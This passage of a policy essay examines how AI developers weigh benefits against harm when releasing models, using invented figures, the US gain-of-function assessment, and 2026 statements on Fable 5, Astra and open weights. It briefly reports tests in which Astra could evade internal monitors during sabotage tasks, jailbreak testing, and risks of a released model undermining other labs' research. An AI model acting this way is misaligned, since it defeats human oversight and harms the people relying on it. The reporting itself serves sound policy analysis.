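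The rule also seems to protect people more from harm caused by action than from harm caused by delay. Someone who dies waiting for a treatment loses as much as someone who dies because an attack closed an emergency department. But Hansson's right concerns risks that other people impose, and a developer that withholds a model did not cause the patient's disease. On an expected-value view, that difference is irrelevant. The right can be overridden, though, so a supporter of Hansson's rule could still accept a small extra risk of attack to prevent a very large number of deaths.

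### What an offset claim has to show

On any of these views, a developer who claims that a release's benefits offset its harm needs to know how large the benefit is, who receives it, whether the release causes it, and whether people would otherwise lose it or only get it later. Developers can easily overstate a benefit by counting all of it when the release only brings it sooner.

Suppose a developer expects its hosted model to bring 40 units of benefit a year for the next two years, until a better model replaces it. It could release the model now or spend six months building safeguards first. Releasing it now would add 18 units of harm a year until the safeguards were ready. After that, the model would add 8 units a year under either plan.

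Releasing now brings 80 units of benefit, but people would receive 60 of those even if the developer waited, so releasing now adds only 20. It also causes 9 units of harm during the six months, which leaves a net advantage of 20 − 9 = 11 units.

If people could get 25 of the 40 units from models already on the market, this model would add only 15 units a year, or 7.5 in six months. Immediate release would then be worse than waiting. Publishing the weights now would be worse still, because attackers could keep using the unprotected copies. Harm would stay at 18 units a year for the remaining 18 months instead of falling to 8, adding another 15 units of harm.

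| Invented release now, compared with a safer hosted release in six months | Benefit gained | Harm added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, nothing similar on the market | 20 | 9 | +11 |
| Hosted, partial substitutes on the market | 7.5 | 9 | −1.5 |
| Downloadable, nothing similar on the market | 20 | 24 | −4 |
| Downloadable, partial substitutes on the market | 7.5 | 24 | −16.5 |

The table leaves out any special benefits of downloadable weights, such as privacy. A real assessment should include them. The table also assumes the safeguards will be ready on time. A developer with no realistic plan for them can't describe waiting as a six-month delay.

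The same reasoning applies to a discovery that lasts. If a model would help researchers find a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a year, delaying its release by six months means about 500 more deaths, not the loss of all the lives the treatment will ever save. The treatment's eventual arrival won't reverse those deaths, so it would be wrong to dismiss them. If the treatment is for an outbreak that ends before the safer version of the model is ready, the delay may eliminate the whole benefit.

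A developer should also be careful about what its estimates omit. Hansson warns that cost-benefit analyses tend to leave out effects that are hard to put into numbers. If one option's main drawbacks are easy to measure and another's are not, the comparison will favour the second option. After an attack, for example, a hospital can add up its repair bills but will struggle to put a price on the loss of its patients' trust.

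### When a loss is rare, very large and permanent

A small chance of disaster can turn a net gain into a net loss. Suppose the main example's net gain of 22 units a year leaves out a possible disaster causing 100,000 units of harm. If its yearly probability is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 10 units a year and the release still has a net gain of 12. If the probability is 3 in 10,000, the expected loss is 30 and the release has a net loss of 8. A threefold error in the probability can therefore change whether the release does more good than harm, and Anthropic's low and high estimates for the misuse of new biological weapons differed by a factor of 400.

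Uncertainty about benefits can also reverse the answer. A 1 in 1,000 chance that the model leads to a discovery worth 100,000 units would add 100 units to the expected benefit. A calculation that includes unlikely disasters must also include unlikely breakthroughs, provided that the release makes those breakthroughs more likely.

The two cases often differ in whether the developer can reverse its decision. Suppose both probabilities of disaster are equally plausible, and a year of research would show which is right. Releasing the model now gains an average of (12 − 8) / 2 = 2 units a year.

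| Invented choice | Expected gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Publish weights now, which nobody can recall | 10 × 2 = 20 |
| Wait a year, then release only if the lower probability is right | ½ × 9 × 12 = 54 |
| Offer a hosted model now, and withdraw it after a year if the higher probability is right | 2 + 54 = 56 |

Publishing the weights has a positive expected value, but waiting is much better because it lets the developer avoid the bad case. If the developer can withdraw the model, waiting loses its advantage. This argument relies only on expected value and needs no special ethical rule about irreversible harm. It assumes that the year of research would be informative and that withdrawing the hosted model would remove the risk. The second assumption would be false if someone had already stolen or copied the model.

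Some people think expected value still gives too little weight to disasters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected number of deaths is twice as high in the first case, so minimising expected deaths means choosing the second. Many people would prefer the first because it avoids the larger disaster, but following that preference in many decisions would lead to more deaths on average.

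Hansson argues that averages are most persuasive when a decision affects many similar events. If compulsory seat belts lower expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will actually survive each year. With a single decision about a rare accident, the actual result may be far from the average. Grouping many decisions together helps, but some losses, such as a nuclear war, are too large for any number of good results to even out. The Kaldor-Hicks test requires that the winners be able to compensate the losers, and after such a loss they could not compensate everyone.

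Commey's welfare model takes the social value of a catastrophe as an input, so someone has to make this ethical judgement before using it. Commey also allows for permanent losses from keeping an AI model under central control, for instance if someone compromises the provider or political interests capture it. A developer that counts irreversible harm against publishing weights should check whether its alternative could also cause irreversible harm.

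### How the US assessed gain-of-function research

The United States faced a similar problem with gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new or stronger abilities in order to study it. This research might help people prepare for a pandemic, but it might also start one through an accident or theft. In October 2014 the government paused funding for some studies of influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It then hired Gryphon Scientific, a policy analysis company, to do an independent assessment under a $1.1 million contract, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*.

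Gryphon assessed risks and benefits separately. Its report, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, Meyer and Berger, 2015), divided the work into laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits, each with its own data and methods. Gryphon modelled accidents numerically but assessed benefits in words, after reading the literature, interviewing researchers and comparing the studies with safer alternatives. The National Institutes of Health also commissioned a separate ethical analysis, according to a draft report by the federal advisory board on biosecurity (NSABB, 2016).

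Some of the claimed benefits were ways to reduce the danger from pandemics. NSABB (2016), the minutes of a January 2016 meeting, records Gryphon's finding that only gain-of-function studies could at that time adequately inform decisions about pandemic influenza. Gryphon treated this as a benefit and modelled the risk of accidents separately. That avoided counting the same protection twice, but it gave readers no single estimate of whether the research made a pandemic more or less likely. The board's working group generally considered the assessment thorough but complained that the risks and benefits were not in comparable terms.

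The choice of comparison was also a problem. Gryphon's summary compared modified influenza viruses with the 1918 strain, which caused one of the deadliest pandemics in history, and the working group noted that this set a high baseline. Tom Inglesby, a health security researcher, told the board that the 1918 virus should not be the threshold for acceptable risk. An AI developer can create the same problem by measuring marginal risk against the most dangerous model already available.

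Inglesby also thought the assessment overstated the benefits, mostly because it relied on the opinions of people who supported the research. Gryphon's team said that everyone it had interviewed used both gain-of-function methods and alternatives, and that it had received few strong responses when it approached scientists who used only the alternatives. An AI developer would get similarly one-sided evidence if it asked its most enthusiastic customers what they had gained from a model.

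Steve Eubank of Virginia Tech said that a pandemic could affect the whole world, while the benefits of the research might not reach everyone. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who does this kind of research, criticised the assessment for ignoring the extra precautions that laboratories such as Fouchier's had taken. Both criticisms are reasonable. A good assessor would account for real precautions before asking whether the remaining risk is fair to the people who bear it.

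In *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments*, Lipsitch and Galvani asked whether the research had a public health benefit that safer methods could not provide. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, objected that outsiders had less than a month to comment on about a thousand pages. Because of the time limit, Klotz reviewed only the chapter on laboratory safety and did not examine the benefits.

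The working group's draft recommendations included several conditions that would also suit a claim that a model's benefits offset its harm. Before funding the most worrying studies, the government would have to judge that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. It would expect researchers to share their results widely enough for the world to benefit, and would check from time to time whether the promised benefits were arriving.

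Ten years later, people still disagreed about how far the research had directly led to vaccines, one of the most important benefits. *High Risk Research* (2026), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, found no broad agreement on this, though it reported that the research had improved scientists' understanding of how pathogens infect people and spread.

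## How release statements move from one claim to the other

Gryphon Scientific assessed the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research separately. AI developers often discuss both in a single announcement, so readers have to work out which sentences support the decision to release the model. They can test a sentence by deleting it and checking whether the developer has still given a reason for the release. If so, the decision does not rest on that sentence.

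### Anthropic on Fable 5

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it hoped to release a model of that class once its safeguards were strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. It released Fable 5 on 9 June and said in the announcement that its safeguards had reached that point. It also wrote that models like Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could do "profound good for the world".

| Anthropic's words | What it is claiming | Evidence in the announcement |
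|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are "robust enough for a general release" | Safeguards will stop enough misuse | A bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. In an outside partner's test, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-turn cyber requests. |
| Models have helped defenders "secure critically important software" | Defenders' work is a benefit | Project Glasswing, with no count of repairs or prevented attacks |
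| Models are "speeding up the development of new therapeutics" | Drug research is a benefit | Strong drug candidates for nine of 14 protein targets, and parts of the design process about ten times faster, all with Mythos 5 |

(A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets round a model's safeguards on many different requests.)

The decision depends on the safeguards, which are Anthropic's only answer to its own warning that people could use Fable 5 to cause serious damage. Anthropic would still have explained why it could now release the model if it had left out the two examples of good. The timing supports this reading, because Mythos Preview could already do a great deal of good in April, when Anthropic withheld it. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dianne Penn, a product manager at the company, who attributed the release to "us feeling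 more confident with our safety guardrails".

Most of the evidence for the benefits comes from models that the public could not use. Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview, and the drug results came from Mythos 5. Fable 5, the public model, passed most requests in both fields to Opus 4.8. The Star's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026) quotes an example in which Fable 5 refuses to help a college student find flaws in some software. Anthropic wrote about "models like Fable 5 and Mythos 5", so it could use results from the restricted models in a sentence that also covered the public one.

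In Anthropic's defence, it was announcing both models at once and claimed only that they had the "potential" to do this good. It admitted that its biology safeguards were broader than it wanted and said it hoped to narrow them. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company adjusted its safeguards in September, when it released Fable 5.1, but still limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners. So the announcement was accurate, but a hurried reader could easily have concluded that anyone could now use the new model to design drugs.

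Penn also combined safeguards and benefits, telling CNBC that Anthropic was providing "the right safety guardrails so that it can do asymmetrically more benefits than harm", as quoted by Tech Brew. This is an offset claim in which safeguards improve the balance by reducing the harm, and it doesn't mention defenders.

"Asymmetrically" suggests that the benefits exceed the harm by a wide margin, but the quotation includes no estimate of either. The margin could be wide even if the harm were great. Penn's two remarks are consistent if the benefits explain why Anthropic wanted to release the model at all and the guardrails explain why it did so in June.

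### OpenAI on Astra

OpenAI explained the basis for its decision more clearly. Near the start of its statement of 1 September 2026, it wrote that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It described helping defenders as "a central pillar of our safety approach" much later, at the end of a passage about preventing misuse.

OpenAI's case for releasing Astra doesn't depend on the sentence about defenders, although its placement makes it sound like a hardening claim. Right after that sentence, OpenAI warns that the safeguards will cause "more friction than we ultimately intend", and it later adds that its checks may stop legitimate work, "including defensive cybersecurity".

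OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, lists seven "most important things to know" about the safety of the release. The list includes stronger protection against harmful cyber actions, better resistance to jailbreaks and wider monitoring, but not defenders' use of the model. It also includes the unfavorable findings that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

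The September statement does contain one result that could help defenders. While OpenAI was testing Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI said it was disclosing them to the maintainers. It presented the discovery as evidence of Astra's hacking ability, but the discovery will also protect people if the maintainers fix the flaws and users install the update. That protection would come from tests OpenAI ran before releasing Astra.

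The "central pillar" sentence is easier to defend if "our safety approach" means all of OpenAI's safety work, including Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders. The word "remains" suggests this broader meaning. OpenAI also wrote that it wanted the benefits of AI to be "broadly accessible", but it didn't argue that those benefits justified any remaining risk from Astra. On this reading, neither sentence was part of the argument for release, and OpenAI could have said so.

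### The open letter defending open weights

The most prominent defence of downloadable models in 2026 was Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) explains that the letter followed the release of Kimi K3, a cheap Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. The US government was considering action against open models, and the signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, urged it not to restrict them. They defended open weights in general, but a developer could use the same arguments for a particular release.

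The signatories begin with the benefits of wider access, more competition and greater control for customers. They then concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control of the model. They answer that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models with "comparable capabilities". They add that closed models can fail too, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They give no figures for these claims.

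Without the claim that release strengthens defenders, the signatories' main reply to the risks would be that closed models are risky too. They can't rely on safeguards as Anthropic and OpenAI do, because people can get around a released model's built-in protections by training it further or jailbreaking it, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, points out.

But the argument about comparable capabilities shows only that defenders should have good models, not that everyone should, especially if equal access helps attackers more. The signatories could have strengthened their case by naming defenders for whom hosted models were inadequate, such as Hugging Face, which had needed a downloadable model to investigate its break-in.

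The signatories also use "vulnerabilities" in two ways. They first write, in the context of cyberattacks, that open models let many teams find and repair vulnerabilities, apparently meaning flaws in ordinary software. In the next paragraph, they write about researchers finding vulnerabilities in the models themselves and developing safeguards, and compare this to how public scrutiny can improve the security of open-source software.

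The comparison is weaker for a dangerous model than for ordinary software. The owner of a vulnerable web server wants the repaired version, but an attacker with a useful model has no reason to replace it with a safer one. Scrutiny can improve the next model and help honest users of the current one, but the original copies remain available to attackers.

The Linux Foundation, which signed the letter, uses almost the same argument in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI*. Its heading calls openness "a security posture, not a liability", but the first sentence under it concedes "real and distinct risks". The heading would be justified if defenders gained more than attackers, but showing that defenders need models equal to those attackers have doesn't establish that.

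Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". As worded, this praise applies only to models that pose little danger, so it involves no weighing of benefits against serious harm and leaves open what should happen to a model that is both dangerous and very useful.

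### Citing a defenders' programme in support of a public release

The Fable 5 announcement has the clearest example of this, because Glasswing's partners had achieved their results without a public release.

Anthropic could have made the better argument that Glasswing's earlier repairs left fewer flaws to exploit for anyone who got around Fable 5's safeguards. To support it, Anthropic would have needed to show what share of the flaws that Fable 5's underlying model could find had already been fixed by 9 June.

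The available evidence was not encouraging. By May, maintainers had fixed only about 6% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had disclosed. Anthropic's partners may have done much better with their own products, but the announcement includes no figure for those fixes.

### Offering discovered flaws as prevented harm

In April, Anthropic announced that Mythos had found thousands of flaws. By June it was making the larger claim that its models had helped defenders "secure" software. Daniela Amodei's later statement about 33,000 flaws comes close to treating the number of flaws found as the number of attacks prevented.

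The evidence a reader should ask for depends on the verb in such a sentence. A developer who says that defenders "found" flaws needs a count of confirmed flaws, and one who says they "fixed" flaws needs to show patches. "Secured" requires that people have installed the patches. To say that defenders "prevented" attacks, the developer also has to show what attackers would otherwise have done. OpenAI was careful to write only that it was disclosing Astra's two flaws.

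A developer can reasonably publish the number of flaws found first, since that is the earliest result it can measure and a flaw must be known before anyone can deliberately fix it. But Defense One (2026) reported in August that each new bug found is a victory that also leaves more to patch. A rising count may therefore mean that defenders are making progress, that maintainers are falling behind, or both.

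### Answering a risk in one field with a benefit in another

Anthropic's announcement mentions the danger of cyberattacks alongside the promise of new drugs, and the open letter mentions it alongside competition and lower costs. This is reasonable as an offset claim, because a general-purpose model does most of its good outside cybersecurity, and those benefits could also justify a cybersecurity risk. But it is a mistake to suggest that they make anyone safer from attack.

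A developer who makes such a comparison must also say how large the benefits are. Three signatories of the open letter have since released open models, and they mostly give practical reasons for using them. Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Meta promoted Muse Spark Open on its capability and Reflection promoted Beam on the cost of finished tasks. Amazon released Ergo in December, citing speed, low cost and customers' wish to run and adapt the model themselves (Amazon, 2026).

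Amazon's figures come closer than the letter to measuring what a release adds. In Amazon's own programming test, Ergo took an average of 14.3 minutes and cost $1.41 per task, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an existing open model. A customer who ran a million such tasks would save about $170,000 by switching. An offset claim has to rest on this kind of benefit, measured against the nearest substitute, although a real assessment would use customers' own work and include the difference in quality.

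### Using one gain twice

The open letter uses defenders' work to answer the risks of open weights. Its closing paragraph then lists the power to "mitigate risk" among the good things open models can do, next to opportunity and competition. The letter doesn't add up benefits and harms, but an official who used it to do so could easily count defenders' work twice, once as a reduction in harm and again as a benefit.

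Anthropic cited the Glasswing programme in April as part of its reason for restricting Mythos Preview, and in June as an example of the good its models could do. In August, it counted the programme among the benefits in its formal risk-benefit determination. Citing a good result repeatedly is harmless, and the programme did keep producing new repairs, but it would be a mistake to credit each new release with the same repairs. A repair that a partner made in May can make Fable 5's release less dangerous, but it can't be a benefit that Fable 5 produced.

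A date next to each figure would prevent most of this confusion. Readers could then tell which repairs were in place before a release and which happened because of it, and count each repair once in any decision.

### Falling back on benefits when hardening is in doubt

The open letter's signatories argue in two sentences that open models help defenders, then soon return to competition and the danger of concentrating AI in a few companies. Those last two arguments would hold even if open models helped attackers more than defenders. OpenAI's public argument changed over a longer period. In September, OpenAI justified Astra's release by pointing to safeguards, and in October, Sam Altman argued for accepting some harm in exchange for broad access to AI.

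Altman was talking about AI in general and wasn't withdrawing anything OpenAI had said about Astra. People can also have two good arguments for the same decision, and they can honestly rely on the second when the first proves weak, as long as they admit the change.

That admission matters because the benefits then have to outweigh more harm. In the invented example, they would have to outweigh 30 units instead of 18 if defenders prevented nothing. The benefits would still be large enough, but the developer could no longer claim that defenders' work makes the release safer. If the release has to meet a fixed limit on harm, pointing to its benefits doesn't help.

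### The Fable 5 announcement in four lines

The wording in the middle column below is invented, but it uses only information from Anthropic's June 2026 announcement and system card for the two models. The right-hand column lists what a reader would still need to know.

| | What Anthropic could have written | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Classifiers pass cybersecurity requests, and most biology and chemistry requests, to Opus 4.8. Our bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. | How much a successful bypass would cost an attacker, and how much harm it would allow before we stopped it |
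| Hardening | Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to secure software before this release, and can now use Mythos 5. We expect Fable 5 to add little, because Opus 4.8 will answer most requests to find flaws. | How many repairs people had installed by 9 June, and how many attacks those repairs are likely to prevent |
| Remaining harm | The risk of catastrophe from new biological or chemical weapons is low, but higher than for any of our previous models and very uncertain. Breaking our cybersecurity safeguards is extremely difficult but possible. | The expected harm from cyberattacks, and how much of each risk comes from releasing Fable 5 to the public |
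| Benefits | Fable 5 can speed up programming and office work. Our drug-design results come from Mythos 5, and some biomedical researchers will soon be able to apply for access without the biology safeguards. | What people achieve with Fable 5 that they could not achieve with existing models, and what they would lose if we waited |

The statement about remaining harm needs the most work. Anthropic wrote in the system card that its new protections significantly reduced the risk from new biological and chemical weapons, compared with releasing Fable 5 without them. That shows the protections are useful, but the realistic alternative was to keep the model restricted, so readers need to know how much more risk the public release created than restricted access would have.

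Keeping Fable 5 from the public would not have removed all of the risk. Anthropic thought that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining the model's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing its weights, which Anthropic would have held either way. But general release created two new ways for a misaligned model to cause harm, by undermining research at other AI companies or decisions inside major governments. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment very low, but only these two additions should count against the decision to release the model.

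The benefits need a similar comparison. Stripe's one-day code change is impressive, but the announcement doesn't give the time Opus 4.8 would have taken. Anthropic also wrote that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release Fable 5 sooner. An estimate of what users would have lost by waiting another month would help readers judge whether the earlier release justified those safeguards.

Anthropic would still have to say how the four lines led to its decision. It could have released Fable 5 because it considered the remaining harm acceptable in itself, or because it thought the benefits justified that harm. Penn's remark to Fortune suggests the first reason, and the remark to CNBC suggests the second. The difference would matter if Anthropic later learned that the remaining harm was twice what it had thought. A company that had promised to keep harm below a limit might then have to withdraw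 the model, while one that relied on benefits could keep it available as long as they still outweighed the harm.
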